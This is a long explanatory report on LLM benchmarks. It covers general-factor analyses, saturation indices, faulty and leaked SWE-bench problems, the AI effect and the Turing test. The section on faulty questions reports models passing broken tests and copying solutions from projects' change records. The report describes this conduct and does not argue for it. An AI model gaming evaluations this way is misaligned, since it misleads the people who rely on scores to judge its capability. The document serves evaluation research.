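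In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analyzed the scores of 77 base models (models without instruction tuning) on eight benchmarks covering areas such as knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three explained about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all eight benchmarks, the second emphasized mathematics and coding, and the third emphasized programming.

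Ruan and colleagues also tested whether these components could predict performance on tasks outside the eight benchmarks, which is the most important test of a proxy. They used the components to predict how well models would do as agents, carrying out tasks through a series of actions. They report that a formula fitted only to weaker models accurately predicted GPT-4's results. Ordinary benchmark scores, taken together, therefore predicted performance on a rather different kind of task. But the formula relied on several components, and the researchers identified programming ability as the most important for agents, so a general average alone might have predicted less accurately.

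More recent models show the same pattern. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks, using data from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark's loading, which is roughly its correlation with the factor, was above 0.76. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the first factor accounted for almost 70% of the variance in another large dataset. Up to three components in that dataset were larger than chance would produce, and the researchers kept all three for prediction.

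Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports the lowest figure, with the first component accounting for about half the variance in the data behind Epoch's composite index. The weights were all positive and fairly even. Among the benchmarks that mattered most, they ranged from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath (research-level mathematics problems) to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

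### Why do the percentages differ?

Much of the difference between these percentages, which range from 50 to 80, comes from what the researchers did with the scores rather than from disagreement about how general the models are.

Some of them used principal component analysis and others used factor analysis, which are easy to confuse. A principal component captures as much of the total variance as possible, including variance from the quirks and errors of single benchmarks. Factor analysis separates the variance that benchmarks share from the variance peculiar to each one, and models only the shared part as the product of common factors. *One Capability or Many?* therefore prefers factor analysis for studying what the benchmarks measure. For the ten benchmarks that correlate at 0.73, the first principal component holds 76% of the total variance. A single factor would account for 73% of the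 total variance and 100% of the shared variance. A paper could report any of these three figures, all from the same table, as "variance explained".

The first component is also larger for a set of similar exams than for a set that mixes exams with other kinds of work. Epoch AI's data included tests on answering questions about videos and running a factory in a computer game, which probably helps explain its low figure. Epoch AI also filled in many missing scores with estimates from the five most similar models, which may have moved the result in either direction. The first component's share also grows when there are fewer benchmarks, even if they are no more closely related. For benchmarks that correlate at 0.73, the share is 86.5% with two benchmarks and 76% with ten.

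The choice of models probably matters most. If someone tested a group of six-year-olds and adults on vocabulary and arithmetic, the scores would correlate strongly, mainly because the adults are better at both. The correlation would be weaker among adults alone. A collection of models that runs from small, old ones to large, new ones is like the mixed group. Comparing the models' 75% with the 40% to 60% for people therefore doesn't show that intelligence is more general in machines. The human figures come from people who differ much less from one another than GPT-2 does from a current model.

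### Do differently labelled benchmarks measure different things?

If a general factor dominates, labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" might not distinguish much between benchmarks. Desai and colleagues tested this with their 53 models. They collected 17 capability and 39 safety benchmarks, dropped eight that were saturated or had formatting problems, and compared the model rankings from the rest within and between labels.

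Except for summarization, the labels on capability benchmarks made little difference to how closely their scores correlated. Scores on a reasoning benchmark often correlated as strongly with scores on a knowledge benchmark as with scores on another reasoning benchmark.

Desai and colleagues confirmed this with the answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the models' results and tried to predict them, giving each model either a single ability score for both benchmarks or a separate score for each. They measured accuracy by the chance that a method would rate a right answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one. Using separate scores raised this chance by 0.011 on average when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. Separating reasoning from knowledge was therefore no more useful than separating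 two tests of reasoning. The results were similar for models from before and after October 2024.

The method can detect a real difference. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it wrongly declines harmless ones. Models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal, and using separate scores improved the predictions by 0.062.

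Scores on safety benchmarks generally did not rise together. Two benchmarks with the same label, such as bias or refusal, were often weakly correlated, and sometimes had a correlation near or below zero. This may be because "bias" covers several different things, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge, and it doesn't necessarily mean that the benchmarks are bad. Still, the general factor found in studies of capability tests does not extend to everything people want from a model, and a high score on it is poor evidence that a model will refuse the right requests.

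Benchmarks may also agree partly because of how they are scored. Among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or grading by another language model, predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared label did (0.275 against 0.138). A model that is good at picking from a list of options will score higher on multiple-choice tests in any subject. That gain would be part of the general factor, even though it would not help the model write a report.

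### Spearman's single ability and Thomson's overlapping samples

Psychologists have argued for over a century about why people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Spearman proposed a single general ability, which he called *g* and described as something like mental energy. In his theory, performance on every test depends partly on *g* and partly on a skill specific to that test. People with more *g* would tend to do better on all the tests, so scores on different tests would correlate.

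In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations could arise without any general ability. He proposed that the mind has a great many small elements and that each test draws on a sample of them. The elements are independent, so being strong in one doesn't make a person more likely to be strong in another. If there are 100 elements, each test uses a random 70, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those 70, then two tests will share 49 elements on average (70% of 70). Their scores will correlate at 49/70, or 0.7. Even with no general ability, the first component of ten such tests would account for 73% of the variance.

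Something similar could happen with language models. A history quiz and a coding problem both require a model to understand English, keep track of a long question and give its answer in the requested form. A model that is better at these things will score higher on both tests.

Correlations alone cannot show whether one general ability produces them, because both accounts predict them. Krakauer separates the correlations, which hardly anyone disputes, from the claim that a single mental capacity causes them. He thinks a general factor in language models would be closer to Spearman's if it came from a shared mechanism, such as the design nearly all of them use. It would be closer to a mere summary if it came from shared training text or from newer models being better. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which applies factor analysis to language models, calls the analogy with human test-takers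 "mathematical (rather than cognitive)".

The cause of the correlations matters to anyone using a benchmark as a proxy. If Spearman's account holds for models, a good score on a few tests is evidence about any task that needs the general ability, including tasks nobody has thought of yet. If Thomson's account holds, the score is evidence only about tasks that draw on many of the same elements as those tests. A new task might share 70% of those elements or 10%, and we can't tell which from the existing correlations.

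### The "deep" and "contingent" worlds

Language models' scores may also rise together because companies build models to sell, and their customers want many skills at once. This cause has no close parallel in people. Epoch AI illustrates the possibilities with two imaginary worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at superficially unrelated tasks. Developers can only improve a model by increasing that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, skills are independent and developers have to work on each one separately. Scores still rise together because developers work on all of them.

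Scores on two unrelated skills can correlate strongly just because some developers have bigger budgets than others. Suppose work on one skill does nothing for the other, and each developer splits its budget equally between them. A model's score on each skill is the sum of two parts. One depends on the size of the budget and is the same for both skills. The other is specific to that skill and depends on things like luck or having the right specialist on the team. If the budget part has a variance of 3 across developers and each skill-specific part has a variance of 1, each score has a variance of 4. The scores share only the budget part, so their covariance is 3 and their correlation is 3/4, or 0.75.

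Money is the only general factor in this made-up industry. Ten skills bought in this way would still have a first component that accounts for 77.5% of the variance, slightly more than Haznitrama and colleagues found in real models.

The same sum also shows why the correlation depends so much on which models are compared. If the comparison included only models from developers with similar budgets, so that the budget part had a variance of 1, the correlation would fall to 1/2, even though the skills would be just as unrelated as before.

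In the contingent world, a benchmark would still be a useful proxy, but only for tasks that developers are paying to improve. A company choosing software to answer customers' emails might never notice the difference, because many companies want such software and developers are paying to improve it. The difference would matter to someone asking whether a model is close to AGI, because AGI has to handle tasks that no one has paid to improve.

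### Removing size and release date

If money and time cause the correlations between benchmark scores, those correlations should shrink when researchers compare models of the same size or age. Two studies have tried to make this comparison statistically.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, uses scores from 4,395 models on 19 sets of puzzles from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. For each set, Kearns fitted a curve that predicted a model's score from its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it, then measured how far each model scored above or below that prediction. With size accounted for in this way, the average rank correlation between puzzle sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies was largely a proxy for scale. A statistical model that let size influence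 several separate capabilities no longer produced such a factor, and it predicted scores on puzzles left out of the fitting better than principal components did.

A correlation of 0.48 is still substantial. But the number of parameters is a crude measure of what a developer spent, because it ignores the amount and quality of the training data. Spending could therefore explain some of the remaining correlation too, but these data are not enough to tell how much.

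Krakauer examined how release dates affect the correlation between benchmarks. He collected published scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025, although only 19 had results on all five of his main benchmarks: GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), MATH (contest mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming problems). The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model scored above or below it. The first component's share fell to 77%, and the average correlation fell to 0.71.

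Newer models being better at everything accounts for some of the general factor, but most of it remains after removing the trend over time. A model that is ahead of its time on one of these benchmarks tends to be ahead on the others too. This is evidence that the correlations don't come only from the passage of time, but it doesn't rule against the contingent world, because a rich developer will be ahead of its time on whatever it pays for. The 77% isn't the true strength of a general ability either. If models had improved over the years because one underlying ability had grown, removing the trend would have removed some of that ability too.

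Krakauer also claims that the general factor has weakened. On four of the benchmarks, the first component explained 79% of the variance among models from before March 2023, 92% among those from the following year, 80% among those from April to September 2024, and 64% among later models. He attributes the decline to specialization, as developers began to build models that reason at length or rely on tools.

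The evidence for a decline is much weaker than the evidence for the factor. The four groups contain three, eight, seven and four models. According to Krakauer's tests, shuffled scores for seven models would give a first component of 64% or more about one time in twenty, and more often for four models. He accepts that the last group is too small to test. Without that group, the decline is from 92% to 80%, which a couple of unusual models could produce.

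Ceilings alone could lower the correlations between benchmarks. By late 2024 the best models had very high scores on several of these benchmarks, which left little room for real differences to show. Suppose two tests measure exactly the same ability, and on each test real differences have a variance of 9 and random error has a variance of 1. Their scores will correlate at 9/10. If a ceiling reduces the variance of the real differences to 1 while the error stays the same, the correlation falls to 1/2, even though the models haven't specialized. Krakauer himself notes that a saturated benchmark is useless for factor analysis.

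Krakauer's other argument for specialization has a mathematical problem. He removed the first component from the scores of the 19 models and found that seven of the ten correlations between the remaining scores were negative, with an average of −0.24 across all ten. He reads this as a trade-off in which models gain one skill at the expense of another. But when the benchmarks have nearly equal weights, as here, removing the first component is much like subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its average on one benchmark must then be below it on others. For *k* equally correlated benchmarks, the remaining correlations always equal −1/(*k* − 1), which is −0.25 for five. Krakauer's average is therefore almost exactly what we would expect without any trade-off. The few positive correlations are more interesting. MATH still correlated positively with GPQA Diamond, and GSM8K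 with HumanEval, which may reflect two kinds of skill or just that some tests are harder than others.

Some of his figures are also inconsistent. He reports 28 correlations among six benchmarks, but six benchmarks form only 15 pairs, and 28 pairs would require eight. Before adjusting for date, he gives an average correlation of 0.82 for the five main benchmarks, which by the formula above implies a first component of about 86%, not 90%. He gives the effective number of dimensions in the scores as 1.9 in one place and 1.23 in another, for the same models and benchmarks. The component sizes he lists imply 1.23. The figures after the adjustment are consistent, since an average correlation of 0.71 gives 77%. The general factor in his data is probably real, but the exact size of the fall from 90% is uncertain.

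### Evidence that could separate the two worlds

Benchmark scores would correlate in much the same way whether or not they reflect one general ability, so the most useful evidence comes from cases where a developer worked hard on one skill. If the scores do reflect one general ability, other skills should have improved too.

Epoch AI may have found such a case in the second component of its own data. Models that scored high on this component tended to be good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or doing simulated office work, and bad at vision and very hard mathematics. The component was named "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest scores were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's.

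Anthropic was known for concentrating on agentic coding, and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world. That seems right, because the component was only borderline statistically significant and is small next to the first one. A deep world could also allow some differences in style between companies. Epoch AI thinks stronger evidence might come from how much developers spend on specialized training data for particular industries, since they would have little reason to buy it if every skill improved along with the others. Even that is inconclusive, because specialized training could improve other skills too.

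In an experiment by Huan and colleagues, training a model on mathematics by trial and error improved its unrelated skills, while training it by imitation damaged them. Skills looked deeply connected in the first case, and in the second they looked even less connected than they would if scores rose together only because of circumstance. Whether skills rise together seems to depend partly on how developers train the model. If so, a general factor may appear in one generation of models but not the next, even if the benchmarks stay the same.

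Another approach is to give models an unusual test and see whether the general factor predicts the results. Haznitrama and colleagues came close to doing this with tests that psychologists use on people. Across ten models, scores on the full set correlated at 0.86 with an average of standard benchmarks, as we would expect in the deep world. But one part, a picture version of Raven's Progressive Matrices in which the model has to find the missing piece of a visual pattern, correlated at only 0.09 with that average. If the comparison used all ten models, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The models were also worse with images than with text throughout, so the puzzle may have measured their ability to see the pattern more than their ability to reason about it.

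Epoch AI proposes a similar test, using an unusual benchmark that models can't have been trained on, but expects it to be hard to carry out. Outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for it. Benchmarks also tend to attract attention when the best models do badly on them, so a search for unusual ones would turn up a disproportionate number that seem to contradict the general factor.

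## Why does each benchmark lead to more benchmarks?

Benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them, and the organizers of Humanity's Last Exam designed it to be too hard for those models. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions at the limits of knowledge in their fields, including one about the tendons attached to a small bone in a hummingbird. According to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, the organizers tried each question on leading models and rejected any that a model got right. The final exam had 2,500 questions. When it came out in early 2025, chatbots were scoring above 90% on popular tests, but GPT-4o scored 2.7% on this one and o1, OpenAI's strongest model, scored 8%.

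The exam is part of a cycle that usually goes like this. Researchers publish a test, and people take its scores as a sign of general capability. Developers then have a reason to raise the scores, and eventually their models do almost as well as the test allows. But users keep finding things the models can't do, which shows that the models don't yet have general intelligence. Someone collects those failures, or looks for more, and turns them into a new test. Because current models fail it, the new test looks like a better measure of what was missing, and people begin to take its scores as a sign of general capability too.

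The cycle would be weaker if people read each score as a result on one task. Akhtar and colleagues point out that when a valid benchmark for a clearly defined skill saturates, this can mean that models have mastered the skill. A company that wanted software to solve grade-school word problems would have no use for a harder test once a model solved them all. People who hoped to learn about reasoning in general from the word problems still don't have their answer, so they need another test.

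### The AI effect

People often stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a habit known as the AI effect. Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) credits the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the line that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Hofstadter himself later changed his mind about chess in this way.

When a critic says a task requires intelligence and then picks a different task after a machine does it, AI researchers often call this moving the goalposts. On this view, no result could ever satisfy the critic. But the critic may instead have learned something. He thought the task required general intelligence because people use theirs to do it, and the machine then did it by a narrower method. In that case he is right to drop the task, just as doctors should drop a blood test for a disease once they find that healthy people often test positive.

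One way to tell these apart is to check what people said before the result came in. Humanity's Last Exam said that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest AGI. Anyone who agreed in 2025 can say the same about a high score today without changing their standard. It is harder to defend someone who cited the early 8% score as evidence that AGI was far off and now says that high scores mean nothing. A low score can be evidence against general capability only if a high score would be some evidence for it.

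A pass and a failure can differ greatly in strength as evidence, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we give a model a 10% chance of being generally capable, and that a generally capable model would pass a test 95% of the time, while any other model would pass it half the time. A failure would lower our estimate from 10% to about 1%, but a pass would raise it only to about 17%. So a critic can, without contradiction, treat a failure as nearly decisive and a pass as a minor point in the model's favour, though to a developer this will look much like moving the goalposts.

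The University of Sydney article goes further, arguing that the 38.3% Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached on the exam by the time of writing shows only that models have got better at the kinds of questions it contains. That could be true of much of the gain, but the article cites no results from other tasks, and models that do well on one capability benchmark usually do well on others.

### Scores near the ceiling

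SuperGLUE replaced GLUE after only about a year. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, lasted longer. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it in March 2023, and after that leading models' scores levelled off, even though the same models were making double-digit gains elsewhere, as the newsletter article *BYOB* recounts. In 2024 other researchers released MMLU-Pro, which has more reasoning questions and ten answer choices instead of four.

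Adding answer options to a multiple-choice test reduces how much a model gains by guessing. A model that knows the answers to 60% of the questions and guesses the rest can expect to score 60 + 40/4, or 70%, with four options, and 60 + 40/10, or 64%, with ten. The extra options make the test somewhat harder for weak models, but they barely affect the score of a model that knows nearly all the answers.

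MMLU-Pro was therefore never going to last long. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, list a score of 91.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. They found no published MMLU scores for the four leading models they surveyed in August 2026. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) adds that total scores can't show why results on MMLU-Pro have risen so much. Models may have become more capable, or the questions may have been in their training data. Researchers would need the models' answers to individual questions to find out which.

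Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have also climbed. Agarwal and Jain report 64.7% for Claude Opus 5, but the model could use tools, so the figure isn't directly comparable with scores from early 2025. Those early scores were low partly because the organizers had removed every question that models could already answer, which complicates any forecast based on the trend.

### Missing kinds of task

People also build new benchmarks because the old ones cover too little. BIG-bench, released in 2022 to address this problem, has 204 tasks contributed by several hundred researchers, on subjects from linguistics and physics to social bias. A benchmark that broad is harder to game by training for one kind of question, and Akhtar and colleagues mention BIG-bench as an example of how to slow saturation.

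Researchers also made harder versions of BIG-bench. They collected the tasks on which models still did worse than the average person into BIG-Bench Hard. Models are now close to perfect on many of these, so BIG-Bench Extra Hard followed in 2025. The best general-purpose model scored 23.9% on it, according to *BYOB*. The full BIG-bench is now used so little that Akhtar and colleagues had to leave it out of their study, because they couldn't find a sufficiently up-to-date table of results.

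Another gap is in languages other than English, and filling it has produced many benchmarks. Agarwal and Jain list ten for Indian languages and culture, half of which are Indian-language versions of older English tests, including MMLU. None has become the standard. The company Sarvam AI reports results on two of these benchmarks for its smaller model, but on only one of those two for its larger model. Comparing Indian models in Hindi is therefore difficult despite the number of benchmarks, because very few of the scores are comparable.

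Several groups noticed the same gap in the tests of Indian languages at about the same time, and each built its own benchmark to fill it. This is a different problem from saturation, because the models had not beaten the existing tests.

### Faulty questions and leaked answers

SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, has had two successors, and OpenAI has endorsed and then disowned both. The original came out in 2023. It has 2,294 problems from 12 open-source projects (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). Each problem gives the model a bug report or request that the project's programmers have already dealt with, along with the code as it was before they did. The model has to change the code without seeing the tests that decide whether it has succeeded. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and the rest check that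 the change hasn't broken anything else.

Some of the tests turned out to be unfair. In 2024 OpenAI had programmers review 1,699 of the problems, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress on this version had slowed. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were the cause of the slowdown. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts.

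At least six engineers examined each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was tests that required details missing from the problem description. In one case, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name for the function will fail. Other tests checked for features that were not in the description.

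About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If no honest solution could pass any of them, the highest possible honest score would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so the slowdown in scores may have been mostly due to the faulty problems rather than the models' limits.

The answers had also leaked, because the problems come from public code that AI developers use as training data. OpenAI had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could recite some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this for one problem when given only its identification number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, in one case after recalling the project's release notes. Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *SWE-bench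 Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, but withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to 8 July 2026. By then, the best score on its 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. An automated review supervised by researchers put the share at 27.4%, and a team of engineers put it at 34.1%.

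These figures imply that models have been passing broken problems. If 30% are broken, a model that solved every sound problem and no others would score 70%, so a model at 80.3% must have got at least 10 points from broken ones. This could happen because some tests let incomplete fixes through, or because a model correctly guesses an unstated requirement. Some models also copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because models were finding the solutions in the projects' records of past changes.

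OpenAI had an obvious reason to find fault with SWE-bench Pro. It published the second audit in the same week that it released GPT-5.6 Sol, which Agarwal and Jain list at 73.0% on that benchmark, well below the best score at the time. But the detailed examples are convincing, and the first audit has some outside support. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, built an AI auditor that reads a benchmark's files and looks for faults. It flagged both of the Verified problems that OpenAI had used as its main examples of bad tests, without access to OpenAI's post.

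The same auditor went through 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major faults in 25.7% of them. The rate was lowest in mathematics (13.2%), where the answer is usually a number, and highest in safety (42.2%) and medicine (41.5%). The true rates may be much lower. When Wang and colleagues compared the auditor's findings on three benchmarks with faults that people had identified, only 41% to 58% of its findings closely matched one of those faults. Some of the others may have been real faults that people had missed. But if only half of the tasks it flagged had major faults, that would still be about one task in eight.

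A new benchmark can be a repair of an earlier one as well as a harder test. The repairs to SWE-bench have not gone well, and OpenAI says this is because all three versions came from the same kind of material. Programmers wrote the original reports and tests for one another, often after long discussions, and did not intend them as an exam. The company now wants experienced developers to write problems specifically for testing models.

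### Distance from real work

Even a faultless exam leaves out most of what people do at work, which gives researchers another reason to build new tests. OpenAI designed GDPval to be closer to that work, with tasks that come from real jobs and call for the kinds of things professionals hand in, such as project documents and data analyses. Experts in each field write the tasks privately, which makes leaks less likely, and trained reviewers judge each answer as a whole.

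A program can grade the mathematics exams by checking a number, but a project plan can be good or bad in many ways, and there is no stored answer to compare it with. Reviewers have to judge the whole answer, which OpenAI admits takes a lot of resources. The results therefore depend on the reviewers, and the grading leaves out parts of a job that don't end in a document, such as finding out from a client what the document should be about.

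Other tests follow a model through a longer piece of work. In Vending-Bench, a model runs a vending-machine business for months of simulated time, ordering stock, negotiating with suppliers by email and paying daily fees. In one run that *BYOB* describes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, wrongly treated a delivery as having arrived and failed to restock the machine. It then tried to close the business, which the simulation doesn't allow, and complained about "unauthorized" fees when the charges continued. A model could make mistakes like these even with an excellent MMLU score.

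Such tests are slow and expensive. One run of Vending-Bench can take 60 to 100 million tokens, the word fragments developers use to measure a model's output. Finding people to mark the answers also gets harder. In early 2026, 11 mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten research problems from their own unpublished work. In some of those fields, only a few dozen people in the world might be able to check a solution. The shortage of qualified graders may eventually slow the cycle for the hardest tasks, since a test is useless without someone who can check the answers.

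### Who gains from a new benchmark?

These reasons would be enough to produce new benchmarks, but people also benefit from making them. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) observe in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that a lasting benchmark defines what counts as progress and gives later researchers a direction to follow. Its makers therefore have a lot of influence. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks, so a researcher can build a career partly on making them.

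*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that many new benchmarks repeat existing practice and add little insight. We would expect this whether researchers were building benchmarks for the credit or were all honestly trying to fill the same gaps without talking to one another, as seems to have happened with Indian languages. I know of no evidence that distinguishes between these explanations.

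Developers benefit from having many benchmarks to choose from. Agarwal and Jain found that the leading companies didn't report a common set of benchmarks and tended to publish results that showed off their own model's strengths. In their comparison, Claude Opus 5 had the best score on SWE-bench Pro, but Anthropic had published no Opus 5 scores for three other coding benchmarks on which GPT-5.6 Sol had the top listed score. A reader can't tell whether Opus 5 would have done badly on those or Anthropic just didn't run them.

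The more benchmarks there are, the easier it is for a developer to find one that its model wins. Suppose five models are equally good and luck decides which comes first on each benchmark. With three benchmarks, a given model has a 1 − (4/5)³, or 49%, chance of winning at least one. With ten, it has an 89% chance. Real results are correlated across benchmarks, so these chances are too high for a weak model, but several leading models are usually close enough that more benchmarks improve each one's chance of winning at least one.

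Good scores can also bring in money. Dave and colleagues describe investors funding companies with high scores, journalists reporting the scores, and customers using them to judge qualities they can't check themselves. This account is the basis for a computer simulation, so it describes plausible pressures but doesn't measure them. A company that builds its own benchmark, as OpenAI did with GDPval, has a particular advantage because it chooses both the tasks and which results to publish. That makes independent results more valuable, but it doesn't make GDPval a bad test, and OpenAI may well be right that exams provide too little evidence about performance at work.

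### How many benchmarks are there?

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) counted 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing alone, using data from Papers With Code, a website that collected published results. The benchmarks covered 947 tasks, or about four benchmarks per task. Their number began to rise in 2013 and grew fastest around 2017 and 2018.

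Researchers had hardly used many of the benchmarks. Only 51% had results from three or more dates, so nearly half had almost no record of progress. The most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90%, and in computer vision the top 5% appeared in as many as the other 95%.

Koch and colleagues had found a similar concentration in 2021. According to Ott and colleagues' summary, a few well-known organizations had introduced a large share of the widely used datasets, and the imbalance was growing. Researchers were also reusing some of these datasets for tasks other than the original one. Language processing was an exception, with researchers making more new datasets for particular tasks. So the number of benchmarks grew, while most researchers kept using the same few.

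Both studies are now dated. Papers With Code never had complete coverage, and the data that Ott and colleagues used stop in mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out. But one of their findings is still a useful warning about retiring benchmarks too early. They sorted 1,079 records of the best score over time by shape. In 460 of them the best score rose steadily, in 378 it levelled off early, and in 241 it barely moved for a long time and then jumped. Scores can stop rising because models have reached the ceiling, but also because researchers have lost interest or haven't yet found the right method. Anyone who had retired the benchmarks behind those 241 records during the flat period would have missed the jump.

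Akhtar and colleagues looked at 61 reports that major developers published with their models between January 2022 and November 2025. Together, the reports used 190 different benchmarks.

The number of benchmarks keeps growing partly because old ones stay in use. By 2023, RealToxicityPrompts, a test of whether models produce offensive text, could no longer distinguish between versions of GPT, but researchers were still using it widely after 2024. Sarvam AI still reports MMLU, on which its larger model gets 90.6%. Agarwal and Jain included SWE-bench Pro in their August 2026 comparison, a month after OpenAI had disowned it. Old benchmarks remain useful because comparing a new model with one from 2023 requires scores from the same test, and MMLU may still be a fair challenge for a smaller company's models.

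### How many are saturated?

Akhtar and colleagues selected 60 text-based benchmarks and judged 29 of them to be saturated. To do this, they used an index based on the gap between the best model and the fifth best. If *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the two scores, written as fractions, the first step is to divide the gap by its standard error:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/√(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*m* + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)/*m*)

The index is then exp(−*R*²), which equals 1 when the two scores are the same and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. If *m* were the number of questions, *R* would be the ordinary statistical measure of how far apart two scores are. By default, though, Akhtar and colleagues set *m* to the square root of the number of questions, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands and they didn't want the huge ones to look unsaturated merely because of their size.

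Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth scores 90% on a benchmark with 2,500 questions. Then *m* is 50, the standard error is √(0.0736/50 + 0.09/50), or 5.7 percentage points, and *R* is 2/5.7, or 0.35. The index is exp(−0.12), or about 0.88. Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark with an index of 0.7 or more as saturated, so this one would be among the 29.

The choice of *m* greatly affects the result. With *m* at 2,500, the standard error is only 0.8 points, *R* is about 2.5 and the index is 0.002. By the usual test, the first model is clearly better than the fifth, so the benchmark still separates the top models. Akhtar and colleagues tested the effect of this setting across their whole collection. The order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands.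 The ranking is therefore fairly trustworthy, but the count of "29 of 60" depends heavily on a choice that could reasonably have been different.

The index also doesn't check whether scores are near a ceiling, although Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation requires it. Five models that all score 30% get an index of 1. The researchers acknowledge this and call such a benchmark stagnated, but say it is often hard to tell stagnation from saturation. The tables of results are sometimes out of date, which can cause the opposite error. Akhtar and colleagues describe BIG-Bench Hard as unsaturated, for example, while *BYOB* says that models are nearly perfect on many of its tasks. A table with one strong recent model and four old ones would show a wide gap and a low index however easy the benchmark had become.

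Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend with age was too weak to rule out chance. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. For example, the same scores of 92% and 90% on a benchmark with 40,000 questions would give an index of 0.61 instead of 0.88.

Akhtar and colleagues also report that benchmarks with private test questions were about as saturated as public ones, and they advise benchmark makers against relying on secrecy alone. The advice is sensible, but it rests on a comparison of 56 public benchmarks with only four private ones. If two of the four were saturated, the true rate for private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Secrecy should also help with some problems but not others. If the SWE-bench problems had come from private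 code, the models could not have memorized the fixes, but the tests would still have rejected correct solutions, and better models would still have reached the ceiling.

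## Can a test be designed to measure general intelligence directly?

A few researchers have tried to build a test of general intelligence itself, rather than infer it from scores on narrower tests. If one of them succeeded, a high score would show that a model had general intelligence, so nobody would need to replace the test each time a model did well on it.

The mathematician Alan Turing made the first attempt in 1950. In his test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A conversation can turn to any subject, so a machine would seem to need broad ability to pass as human. Language models can now pass the test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people hold five-minute conversations with a person and a program at the same time. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as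 the human 73% of the time when it was told to act like a shy young person who knew internet culture, and 36% of the time without that persona.

This changed few minds about AGI. Five minutes of small talk uses few human abilities, and the persona doubled the score by improving the model's acting without making it more capable. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* adds that Turing meant the game mostly as part of a philosophical argument. Anyone who uses it as a real test leaves defining intelligence to the judges, who have no clear definition either.

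### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet begins his own proposal by criticizing tests of skill, because developers who know the task in advance can make a system as good at it as they like. One way is to build in knowledge of the task, as with ANALOGY, a 1960s program that could only solve analogies.

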